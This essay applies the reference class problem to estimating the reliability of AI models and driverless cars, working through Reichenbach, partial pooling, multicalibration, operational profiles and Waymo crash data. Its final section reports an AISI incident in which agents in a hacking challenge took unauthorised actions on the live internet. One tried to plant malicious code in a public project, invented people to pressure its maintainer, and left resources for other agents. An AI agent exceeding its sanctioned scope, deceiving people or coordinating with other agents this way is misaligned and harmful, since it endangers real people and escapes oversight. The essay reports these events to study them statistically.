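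Devanesan was replying to Jonathan Fuller, who had proposed that doctors treat a patient's risk as a degree of belief. Suppose 3% of a population has a heart attack within ten years. A doctor who knows nothing else about a patient from this population can reasonably be 3% confident that she will have one. But if the doctor knows that she smokes, has diabetes and is an athlete, he has to choose between the rates for those groups or combine them, and treating risk as a degree of belief doesn't help him do either.

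Hájek split the problem in two. The metaphysical question is what the probability of an event really is. He answered that an event has a probability only given some condition, much as a town has a distance only from somewhere else. On this view, Smith's three survival rates don't conflict, because each is conditional on something different.

This answer makes conditional probability basic, whereas textbooks usually make unconditional probability basic by defining the probability of A given B as P(A and B) / P(B). Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, reports that Hájek and others think this formula sometimes gets conditional probability wrong. Suppose we pick a point on the Earth's surface at random. Given that it lies on the equator, the chance that it lies in the western hemisphere is clearly one half. But the equator has no area, so the probability of picking a point on it is zero,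 and the formula gives 0/0.

Mauricio Suárez, whose account of propensities Devanesan draws on, objects that the conditions producing an outcome determine which probability model applies to it, so we shouldn't treat them as one more event to condition on within a model. A more practical objection is that the manager can accept that the model's failure probability is one number given "billing conversation" and another given "Portuguese", and still not know which to use when she decides whether to send this customer to a clerk. Hájek conceded this, calling it the epistemological problem, and didn't claim to have solved it.

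### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, proposed in 1949 that we use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, illustrates the rule with a neighbour's dachshund. Someone who knows the rate of fleas among dogs and among dachshunds should use the rate for dachshunds to estimate the chance that this dog has fleas. The rule suits this case because breed may well matter and there are plenty of dachshunds to count.

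Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how many cases make statistics reliable. A manager who thinks 30 conversations are enough will use the Portuguese ones and get a limit of 9.5%. One who requires a limit of 1% or less needs about 300 clean trials in the class, so she will go back to disputed charges or the whole log.

Very narrow classes also cause trouble. The class that contains only Flint is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and its flea rate must be either 0% or 100%. This does not justify concluding that Flint's probability of having fleas is 0 or 1. The requirement of reliable statistics rules this class out, because nobody knows which rate is true.

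Reichenbach's rule doesn't rule out a class that somebody has built to give a particular answer. Thorn asks how likely Flint is to live to twelve, and considers the class made up of Flint and all dachshunds that die before twelve. Flint belongs to this class, it is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and we know that almost none of its members reach twelve. By Reichenbach's rule, then, Flint will almost certainly die before twelve. Most philosophers exclude such classes by requiring that the description be "projectable", meaning suitable for induction. Goodman showed with his "grue" example that it is hard to say what makes a description suitable.

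### When a narrower class overrides a broader one

Later philosophers, including John Pollock, treated the statistical syllogism as a defeasible inference, one that a person may draw unless she learns something that undermines it. If 5% of dogs have fleas, that is a reason to give Flint, a dachshund, a 5% chance of having them. Learning that dachshunds have a different rate defeats the inference.

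Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a real case in which somebody ignored the narrower class. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, belonged to the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so she may have relied on the share of Black people at the club who were attendants. But every attendant wore a uniform, and she could see that Franklin did not. None of the Black people at the club without a uniform were attendants.

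The rule is clear when both rates are known precisely. But the manager has a tight limit for the broad class and a loose one for the narrow class. Henry Kyburg's rule for this situation compares the ranges of values that each rate could have. The narrow class overrides the broad one unless the broad class's range lies entirely inside the narrow class's range. In Thorn's example, 25% of Californians have a degree, and the share among southern Californians is between 10% and 40%. Because 25% lies inside that range, Kyburg's rule lets us use it for a southern Californian.

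If the manager treats her 95% limits as ranges, the failure rate is between 0 and 0.1% for all conversations and between 0 and 9.5% for Portuguese ones. The first range lies inside the second, so Kyburg's rule lets her use the first for a conversation in Portuguese. This seems too generous. The Portuguese range is wide because she has little evidence about Portuguese conversations, and that is a poor reason to assume the overall rate applies to them.

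Pollock and Fahiem Bacchus held that a narrow class overrides a broad one only if the two lead to inconsistent conclusions. "At most 0.1%" and "at most 9.5%" are consistent, so on their rule too she may use 0.1%. Thorn argues that all three philosophers' conditions let some inferences stand that should be defeated, and gives an example in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*. Suppose that one class contains another, that at most 60% of one have some property, and that at least 60% of the other do. For an individual in both classes, the two conclusions are consistent only if the probability is exactly 60%, but the two bounds are too vague to justify such a precise figure.

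Thorn prefers expected frequencies, the rates a person expects given all she knows. Somebody who knows only that 5% of dogs have fleas also expects a rate of 5% in the class that contains only Flint, so that class doesn't conflict with the class of dogs. For Portuguese conversations, the expected failure rate depends on how much the manager expects languages to differ, and she can't learn that from a log that contains no failures.

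### Homogeneous classes and model selection

Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if no further division of it changes the rate. To find one, an assessor starts with a broad class and divides it by every feature that changes the rate, and by no others. For example, a die has the same chance of landing on six on Mondays as on Tuesdays, so dividing its throws by day would only leave fewer to count in each class. Where a feature does change the rate, Salmon's rule leads to a narrower class, as Reichenbach's does.

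Roth and Tolbert point out that no finite amount of data can establish that a class is homogeneous, because the definition of homogeneity covers every possible way of dividing the class. There may also be no useful homogeneous class. If the company has set the model to always give the same answer to the same input, the outcome depends entirely on the input, and every homogeneous class has a failure rate of either 0% or 100%.

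The support model's log contains no failures, so by Salmon's rule the whole log looks like one homogeneous class. But if the model failed in one in twenty Portuguese conversations, there would still be a 21% chance that the first 30 went well and the log looked the same.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng suggested in 2009 that we treat the choice of a reference class as model selection, the statistical problem of choosing between simpler and more complicated models. His main example was Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler arrested at JFK Airport in New York in 1991. Shonubi's sentence depended partly on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips. Prosecutors estimated this from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport between his first and last trips. They could have used a different airport, period or group of smugglers, and the courts had no agreed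 way to choose.

One standard tool for model selection is Akaike's information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2 × (number of rates fitted) − 2 × ln L.

L is the probability of the observed data when each rate has its best-fitting value, and the preferred model is the one with the lowest AIC. Adding a rate never worsens the fit, so the first term penalises each extra rate.

Suppose that six of the 3,000 conversations had failed, three of the 30 in Portuguese and three of the other 2,970. The AIC is 88.6 with a single failure rate for the whole log and 70.9 with separate rates for Portuguese and the rest, so the criterion favours treating Portuguese as its own class, with a failure rate of 10%. Model selection works well in cases like this, because the difference is large and the manager had an obvious reason to look for it.

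With fewer failures, AIC can split the data on too little evidence. If only one Portuguese conversation and three others had failed, separate rates would still have the lower AIC, at 60.2 against 63.0 for a single rate. The estimated failure rate for Portuguese would then be 3.3%, based on one failure. Even with plenty of data, AIC selects an irrelevant two-way split about 16% of the time. A manager who tries a hundred such splits, such as odd and even account numbers, should expect it to select about sixteen of them.

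The actual log contains no failures, so a single rate and separate rates both fit it perfectly. The AIC is 2 for a single rate and 4 for separate rates, and without failures it always favours the broadest class available. This preference for simplicity is reasonable when no data contradict it, but it isn't evidence that the model is as reliable in Portuguese as in other languages.

### Two classes that overlap

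Reichenbach's rule gives no answer when an individual belongs to two classes and neither contains the other. Suppose that 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve. In Thorn's example, a dachshund is both, and nobody has figures for small boarhounds. Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion and collecting statistics on the overlap.

This is cautious, but an insurer who has to quote a premium today can't follow it. Thorn thinks it is reasonable to conclude at least that the probability is between 40% and 60%. Even that is an assumption, because the rate in the overlap could be anything unless one of the two known rates is 0% or 100%. Small boarhounds, for example, might have a hereditary disease that almost no other dog has.

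In the later solution, Thorn calculates a single figure. Robert lives in a block of flats. Of the residents on the south side, 60% own a car, and of those on the third floor, 40% do. Robert lives on the south side of the third floor, and we know nothing else about car ownership there. The calculation goes like this:

1. Form every pair that consists of one south-side resident and one third-floor resident.
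2. Keep only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these, because he can't differ from himself.
3. Work out the share of the remaining pairs in which both own a car.

If the two rates are r₁ and r₂, this share is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

For Robert, the rate is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.24), or 50%. Thorn argues that the class of pairs is more specific than either original class, so its rate should override theirs. When both original rates are above half, the result is higher than either. If both were 60%, for example, it would be 69%.

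The symmetry is appealing in Robert's case, but the formula can give absurd results for rare events. Suppose that 0.1% of all conversations fail, compared with 1% of Portuguese conversations and 1% of conversations about business tariffs. For a Portuguese customer with a business tariff, the formula gives a failure probability of about 0.01%, which is below the overall average even though each feature alone makes failure ten times as likely.

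The formula is wrong because it omits the overall rate. If the two features occur independently among failed conversations and among successful ones, each multiplies the odds of failure by about ten, and the customer's failure probability is about 9%. That assumption may also be wrong, but it at least moves the estimate in a sensible direction.

Wallmann and Williamson (2020), in *The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism*, found another weakness in the same formula, which they derived from a different starting point. Suppose someone knows that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% and is 30% confident, on much weaker evidence, that Fred's cancer will return. She then learns that either both will happen or neither will. The formula gives a 50% probability that both will happen, as if the two figures were equally well founded. They think her answer may reasonably stay closer to 70%.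 A manager who used the formula to combine a rate from 10,000 conversations with one from ten would face the same problem.

Devanesan goes further and doubts that any formula could work without knowledge of causes. Two drugs may each help most patients, but taken together they may help more, cancel each other out or do harm. A doctor who doesn't know how they interact has no rational basis for any particular degree of confidence that the combination will help. That may be too strict, since doctors do know something about how often drugs interact. But the example is a good reason to look at how the support model handles Portuguese and business tariffs before combining two rates, much as Norton advised looking for the local facts behind an induction.

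### Partial pooling

The rules so far mostly pick one class and ignore the rest. Statisticians often use partial pooling instead, which takes a weighted average of the rate in a small group and the rate in the larger population. They assume that each group has its own failure rate and that these rates cluster around an average μ. If f of a group's n trials fail, a common estimate of the group's rate is

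(f + kμ) / (n + k).

The number k measures how alike the groups are, and it is large when the correlation within groups is small. It works like k extra trials at the average failure rate, so a large k pulls a small group's estimate strongly towards the average. This is the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for customers, applied to languages.

For the log with six failures, three of them in the 30 Portuguese conversations, the choice is no longer between 10% and the overall rate of 0.2%. If the manager uses 0.2% as the average, she gets these estimates for Portuguese:

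| k | Weight on the Portuguese conversations | Estimated failure rate in Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

The Portuguese record gets more weight as it grows, so nobody has to decide whether 30 conversations are enough to count as "reliable statistics". With many groups and a fair number of failures, statisticians can estimate k from how much the groups differ. Partial pooling then usually predicts better across the groups than either separate rates or a single overall rate.

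The method can be badly wrong about an unusual group, though. Suppose the model fails in 10% of Portuguese conversations because nobody translated the tariff names, while the other languages all have similar failure rates. The manager would then estimate a large k from the other languages. With k at 1,000, her estimate for Portuguese would be 0.5%, and she would need about 1,000 Portuguese conversations before it reached even 5%. The method assumes that she has no particular reason to think Portuguese differs from the other languages, which is false if she knows about the tariff names.

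The real log contains no failures, so she can't estimate k or μ from it. If she sets μ at 0.1% and k at 1,000, the estimate for Portuguese is 0.097%, almost the same as the μ she chose.

### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem is less serious when a company needs predictions for thousands of customers, as companies often do. They distinguish the individual problem, which concerns one person's probability, from the problem at scale, which arises when two statistical models fit the evidence equally well but disagree about many people.

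Suppose the manager builds a risk model that gives each conversation a failure probability. Each conversation either fails or doesn't, so she can't check a single prediction, but she can check the predictions on a class by comparing their average with the share of conversations in the class that failed. Roth and Tolbert call a model consistent with a class if the two agree within a margin ε. A model that gave every conversation its true probability would be consistent with every class.

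A model can be consistent with many overlapping classes at once, a property known as multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. In a simple version, the manager corrects the model step by step:

1. She finds a class where the average prediction is off by more than ε. Say the model predicts that 1% of Portuguese conversations will fail, but 4% do.
2. She adds the difference, three percentage points, to every prediction in the class.
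3. She checks the other classes again, since the change may have affected them, and repeats the process until every class is within the margin.

The process has to end because every correction lowers the model's mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, with a failure counted as 1 and a success as 0. Correcting an average error of d in a class lowers the mean squared error within that class by d². The mean squared error can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of corrections larger than ε are possible. A manager can also check a long list of classes, because the data she needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of classes, though they grow much faster as the classes get rarer.

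Two models can pass all these checks and still make different predictions. Take the conversations where their predictions differ by more than ε, and divide them into those where the first model predicts more failures and those where the second does. Within each part, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so whatever the real failure rate is, at least one of the averages is off by more than ε/2. Each part is therefore a new class on which at least one model is wrong, and the manager can correct that model there. Roth and Tolbert cite a 2023 theorem by Roth and others that repeating this correction brings the models' predictions within ε of each other on all but a share ε of cases, without making either model less accurate.

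For example, with ε at 5% and an initial squared error of at most 0.1, the procedure takes about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 data points, ignoring constant factors, and it succeeds with 95% probability. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how much information the models use about each person.

A 5% margin is useful for a hospital that predicts which patients will be readmitted, but it is far too wide for serious billing failures, because a model that predicts a failure rate of 0.1% for everybody would count as agreeing with one that predicts 5%. The models could also disagree completely about all the Portuguese conversations and still meet the standard, since those are only 1% of the total. With ε at 0.1% and an initial squared error of 0.001, the same formula gives about 3 billion conversations.

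Agreement also doesn't show that a prediction is right for a particular person. Two risk models that both give every customer the average risk agree perfectly, even if half the customers are at no risk and the other half are at twice the average. Roth and Tolbert accept that their method leaves the individual problem unsolved, and they don't think more powerful learning methods solve it either. Oliver Buchholz had suggested that neural networks might, because they can learn from very detailed descriptions without fitting noise. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same person.

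### Why no method can guarantee a limit for each individual

Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can give a useful separate limit for each conversation, with a 95% guarantee for every one of them, without further assumptions. Their theorems concern prediction sets, ranges meant to contain the outcome of each new case, but the main idea is easy to apply to the support model.

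If one in 3 million conversations is of a certain kind, a log of 3,000 conversations has a 99.9% chance of containing none of that kind. Two models could behave identically except that one always fails in these conversations and the other never does. Their logs will be the same 99.9% of the time, and any method that uses only the log will then give both models the same limit.

If the method's guarantee holds for the second model, the method must set the limit for this kind of conversation at 100% at least 95% of the time. It must then also set the limit at 100% at least 94.9% of the time for the first model, which never fails. The same applies to every other equally rare kind of conversation. If each conversation is unique when described in enough detail, every conversation belongs to such a kind, and the only limit the method can guarantee for it is 100%, which is uninformative.

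A manager can get around this by assuming that similar conversations have similar failure rates. She then has to say what counts as similar, which is the reference class problem again.

She can also settle for a weaker guarantee. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2021 that replacing "every individual" with "every group above a certain size" doesn't help much, because there are far too many such groups. But she can get guarantees for a short list of groups that she fixes in advance. Suppose she wants limits for 20 languages, with 95% confidence that all 20 are right. One way is to calculate each limit at 99.75% confidence, so the chances of error add up to at most 5%. The limit for Portuguese then rises from 9.5% to 18%, and she would need about 6,000 clean conversations in Portuguese to bring it down to 0.1%.

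## Choosing the reference class for a system in use

Reichenbach and Salmon started from a single case and looked for its class. Engineers who assess a system in use usually start from a decision, such as whether to leave the support model running for another quarter. They write down the claim that the decision needs, and only then look for trials that bear on it. The manager's claim could have these parts:

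- Users: the company's present customers, in whatever language they write.
- Conditions: questions about bills, with access that lets the model read accounts but not change them.
- Unit: one conversation.
- Severity: failures at least as bad as telling a customer to pay a charge she doesn't owe.
- Version: version 1 of the service.

Writing down the claim settles several disputes about reference classes. Conversations in Portuguese count as trials because some of the customers write in Portuguese. Conversations with another supplier's model don't, although they may affect the manager's prior. If she wants to promise something to Portuguese-speaking customers in particular, that second claim needs its own evidence.

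The trials should come from the operational profile, which is the list of demands that users make on a system, with the frequency of each. A random sample of real conversations already has the right proportions. If the trials come from somewhere else, such as a test set that an engineer wrote, the manager has to reweight them. She divides the profile into slices, parts picked out by stated conditions such as one language or one kind of tariff, and calculates

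failure probability = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ,

where fᵢ is the share of use that falls in slice i and pᵢ is the failure probability in that slice.

### One model, two mixes of questions

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* builds this formula into a method called HIP-LLM. The study tested four models on datasets including two reading tests, BoolQ and RACE-H. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H asks multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly but 55.2% of the RACE-H questions.

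The formula works for success rates in the same way. For a user who asks nine questions like BoolQ for every one like RACE-H, GPT-4o's success rate is 0.9 × 90.9% + 0.1 × 55.2%, or 87.3%. For a user with the opposite habits it is 58.8%. Here are the same sums for all four models:

| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 90:10 mix | 10:90 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 82.0% | 88.3% | 82.7% |
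| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88.3% | 85.9% | 88.1% | 86.1% |

Sonnet is the best choice for the first user and Haiku for the second. GPT-4o has the highest BoolQ score but the lowest success rate for both users, and it would be the best choice only if more than 97% of a user's questions were like BoolQ. The mix of questions matters much less for a model that does about equally well on every type. Sonnet's success rate changes by about 5 percentage points between the two users, compared with more than 28 for GPT-4o.

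These models are well behind the current ones, and the mixes are invented, so the numbers only illustrate the method. The study's discussion of RACE-H also ranks GPT-4o second of the four models, but its table of scores puts it last.

The study also tested the method on simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6%. With 1,000 to 10,000 trials in each slice, a standard Bayesian estimate was off by 0.7 percentage points with the true profile and by 0.5 with weights copied from the sizes of the test sets. The true profile should normally give better estimates. The copied weights evidently happened to give nearly the right average, so this simulation was a poor test of how much error a wrong profile can cause.

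### Reweighting a clean log

The formula needs a failure probability for each slice, but a log without failures gives only upper limits on these probabilities. Suppose the company is about to open in Portugal, and the manager expects half of next quarter's conversations to be in Portuguese. Her log has 2,970 conversations in other languages and 30 in Portuguese, all without failures.

She can look for the worst combination of failure rates that would still produce a clean log at least 5% of the time. A model that never fails in other languages and fails in 9.5% of Portuguese conversations is just within this limit. With the old mix of customers, it would fail in about 0.1% of all conversations. With the new mix, it would fail in 4.8%. The same 3,000 conversations therefore support a limit about fifty times weaker for next quarter than for the last one. (If the 30 Portuguese conversations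 came from only three customers, even 4.8% is too optimistic.)

For a log without failures, the limit is roughly 3 times the largest value of fᵢ/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of trials in slice i. To get back to 0.1% with the new mix, the manager needs about 1,500 conversations in each half. She has more than enough in other languages and needs another 1,470 in Portuguese. If she thinks the Portuguese share could be anything from 10% to 50%, the limit with her current log ranges from about 1% to 4.8%, and she should use the higher figure.

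Reweighting also lets her test difficult kinds of conversation more often than they occur in use. Suppose 2% of customer conversations concern business tariffs, but she makes them half of a set of 1,000 simulated conversations. Five of the 500 business conversations fail, and so does one of the other 500. The raw failure rate is 0.6%. The reweighted rate, which is what customers would experience, is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.22%.

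But reweighting can't make up for a slice without trials. If the log contains no conversations about business tariffs and they make up 2% of future use, the model could fail in all of them, so the limit on its failure rate is at least 2%. Zhao likewise says that reweighted tests have to cover every demand the claim covers.

### Does reliability belong to a model or to its users?

In a November 2026 article, Zhao generalises the formula into the position that reliability belongs to a model together with its users. Two people with the same model can ask for different things or word the same request differently. They can also have different requirements, so that a blunt email is a success for one and a failure for the other.

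The last difference is easy to overlook because a slice such as "asks why there is a late fee" can look uniform. A tester may type the question as one neat sentence, while customers send half-sentences with a pasted bill. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. So the assessor needs to know how often customers make each request, how they word it, and how often they use each wording. Zhao calls the chance of success across those wordings "local probabilistic robustness".

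Testers also have different purposes. Zhao compares some to a driving instructor, who makes a pupil repeat the hardest manoeuvres, and others to an examiner, who wants to know how the pupil drives on ordinary roads. Most public benchmarks are closer to the instructor's lessons. A model's score on deliberately hard questions is useful for finding faults and ranking models, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

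Part of this position is true by definition, since a failure probability is an average over demands. How much real users differ is an empirical question, and we can't answer it from the HIP-LLM study's scores because nobody measured what those models' users asked. For a model like Sonnet, whose scores vary little, a single figure might be good enough for most users.

Zhao acknowledges that nobody has tested the whole framework on a working service. Zhao also leaves open whether an estimated profile predicts failures in later operation, whether a judge that works well for one group of users works for another, and whether the resulting 95% limits would hold 95% of the time when trials are dependent and habits of use change. Zhao does not cover AI agents, whose earlier actions change the conditions for later ones. Attackers are also a problem because they choose their requests to cause failures,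 so the manager's average over ordinary customers is no guide to what happens when someone tries to extract another customer's account details.

### How to draw the slices

The formula works with any division into slices, so the manager needs a way to choose one. The best guide is a known or suspected cause of failure. For example, untranslated tariff names are a reason to separate Portuguese from English, but nobody has a similar reason to separate even account numbers from odd ones.

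Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use this approach for components such as the camera software of a self-driving car. They list conditions that are likely to affect performance, such as rain, wind and darkness. Each combination of values is a slice, so three conditions with two values each give eight slices. They assume that the failure probability is roughly constant within each slice, estimate it there, and weight the estimates by how often each slice occurs. If the car assigns a 70% probability to rain, a success counts as 0.7 of a success in the rain and 0.3 of one in the dry.

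The method also gives an uncertainty for every slice. For a two-way outcome with the usual setting, this is 2/(n + 2) after n trials. It is 0.07% for the support model's whole log, 6% for the 30 Portuguese conversations, 50% for the two Portuguese disputes, and 100% for a slice without trials. The uncertainty quickly shows where the evidence is thin, but it isn't a limit on the failure rate. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a program that detects people and vehicles in road scenes, and report that it exposed weak spots and gaps in the data that the overall rate had hidden.

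The slices should be no finer than the data can support. Every additional yes-or-no condition doubles their number. With six conditions, the manager has 64 slices of about 47 conversations each, and a slice that size with no failures supports an upper limit of only about 6% on the failure rate. With twelve conditions, she has more slices (4,096) than conversations. Partial pooling helps with small slices, but only if she has some basis for judging how alike they are.

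She should also fix the slices before she sees which conversations failed. Otherwise she can choose slices that produce almost any record she likes. Suppose that six of the 3,000 conversations failed at random. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 0.4%. If somebody at the supplier splits the log in half by an irrelevant feature, such as whether the account number is even, the chance that all six failures land in the same half is 1 in 32. If he tries a hundred such features, he should expect about three to leave one half with no failures. Those 1,500 conversations would appear to support a limit of 0.2%.

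He can get a lower failure rate by combining features. One failure involved a credit note, another came late on a Sunday, and each of the other four had some peculiarity. He excludes every conversation with any of these six features as "outside the intended conditions of use" and is left with perhaps 2,900 conversations and no failures. A critic can do the opposite by finding a description that fits the six failures and hardly anything else, and then reporting a failure rate close to 100%.

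The manager can still add new slices after seeing the failures, since people often discover a cause of failure that way. If three of the six failures involved credit notes, she should look into credit notes. But she should estimate the failure rate for that slice from new conversations, because the ones that suggested it would give a biased estimate.

### Demands that nobody has made yet

Some future conversations won't fit any slice on the manager's list, because no customer has asked anything like them so far. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how often this will happen in 1953, and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate is

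chance that the next demand is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of trials).

A log of ten conversations might contain four about balances, three about late fees, two about duplicate charges and one about a refund. Only one kind appears exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next conversation will be of a new kind is 1/10. The refund conversation is the only one that would have been of a new kind to somebody who had seen the other nine, and the next conversation should be new about as often, or one time in ten.

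If the log of 3,000 conversations is a random sample of use, the 0.1% limit on the failure probability already allows for kinds of conversation that aren't in the log. Suppose 60 kinds appear exactly once. Then about 2% of future conversations will be of a kind that isn't in the log. The 60 conversations were each new relative to all the others, and they all went well. If we treat them as a sample of new kinds, they support a limit of about 5% on how often the model fails with a new kind, and 2% × 5% is 0.1%, the same as the overall limit.

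The estimate matters more when the trials come from a list. If the manager had tested only the kinds of conversation she knew about, her tests would have missed 2% of use, and she would have to add the whole 2% to her limit.

The estimate depends on what the manager calls a kind. If she describes conversations so finely that no two are alike, it is 100%, and if she calls them all "billing", it is zero. The estimate also assumes that trials are independent, but each customer has ten conversations. A customer with a rare tariff brings it up ten times, so it never counts as a kind seen once. She should therefore count customers instead of conversations. If 15 of the 300 customers have a tariff that no other customer has, about 5% of new customers will have one that the model hasn't encountered. The estimate doesn't cover tariffs that the company hasn't introduced yet.

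### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars are a good test of these methods because there is a lot of data and the choice of comparison is controversial. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five American metropolitan areas. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

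Those rates imply about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. If crashes are independent and the estimate for human drivers is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is 79% to 85%. Most of the remaining doubt about injury crashes therefore comes from the human estimate rather than from chance, and that estimate needs its own reference class.

Waymo builds that figure from police reports and the distances people drive in its service areas, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). People don't report every minor crash to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own, so it corrects the human rate for injury crashes by 32%. This correction helps Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be between 74% and 77%, depending on whether the 32% is the share of crashes missing from the records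 or the amount that Waymo adds.

Matching by city makes more difference. *Data* (2026), a news article about Waymo in Phoenix, reports that up to December 2025 Waymo's cars there had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.98 for human drivers, a reduction of 71%. Phoenix is evidently a safer place to drive than the average of the five areas. Comparing Waymo's Phoenix rate with the human rate for all five areas would give a reduction of 85%, and the extra 14 points would come entirely from the mismatch. A Phoenix resident deciding whether to take a Waymo should use the 71% figure.

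The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the roughly 404 that El Español reports human drivers would have had over the same distance. Excluding these crashes leaves about 167 for Waymo and 619 for human drivers, a 73% reduction. The overall 82% reduction therefore partly reflects how much city driving goes through intersections, and there is no reason to expect the same figure on roads with few of them.

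Waymo's comparison covers only city streets, so it can't support a claim about freeways. The company carried passengers on freeways in Phoenix and elsewhere until May 2026, when it paused that service to fix how its cars handle construction sites. According to *Data*, federal records showed no Waymo crash in Phoenix related to freeway construction. Waymo seems right to have treated freeway construction as a separate slice once it suspected a cause of failure, without waiting for crashes.

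A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, gives some independent support. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. For crashes with injuries the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, though, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than people did, as Clubic notes. The whole study covers only about 64 Waymo crashes, so the Austin figure probably comes from a handful, but a good average can still include some conditions with no improvement.

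Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several criticisms, including that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. The result may then mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. The alternative is to compare Waymo with human-driven cars that have automatic emergency braking. I don't think either benchmark is simply wrong, because they support different claims.

 

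A city deciding whether to let Waymo's taxis replace ordinary traffic should compare them with ordinary traffic. Someone who wants to know whether the software drives better than a careful person should compare it with sober drivers in new cars, and the reduction in crashes would presumably be smaller.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that summary figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The dispute is partly about how severe an incident must be to count. The federal reporting rule defines a crash as any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object. Infobae counts 797 such crashes for Waymo in six months, several times the number of injury crashes in Waymo's whole record. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

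Every mile a driverless taxi drives should count towards a claim about pedestrian safety, but a claim about passenger safety needs the miles with passengers on board. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger. An empty taxi has no one inside who could be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least its driver, so the empty taxi's injury rate per mile will be lower even if it drives no better.

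The evidence is weaker for the worst outcomes. Clubic reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a difference of 55, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND study, but that figure assumed no deaths. *Data* describes one in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and was then hit by another vehicle.

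Waymo plans to start in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Its record is good evidence about turning left in Phoenix but much weaker evidence about driving in a Canadian winter, because snow is rare in all five areas the record covers.

### Ten runs out of 122

Records of AI agents are much smaller, and the conditions behind them are often unusual. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with 122 runs in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten runs took unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

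Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, and if the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval would be 4.0% to 14.6%. Dividing the runs by model, which anyone would have thought of before seeing the results, gives very different rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
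| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The 8.2% is therefore an average over AISI's mix of models. A laboratory that ran only Mythos 5 on this challenge should expect a rate closer to 21%.

All of these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files for them to reuse, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. If that agent had behaved differently, several of the other nine runs might have had no unsanctioned actions.

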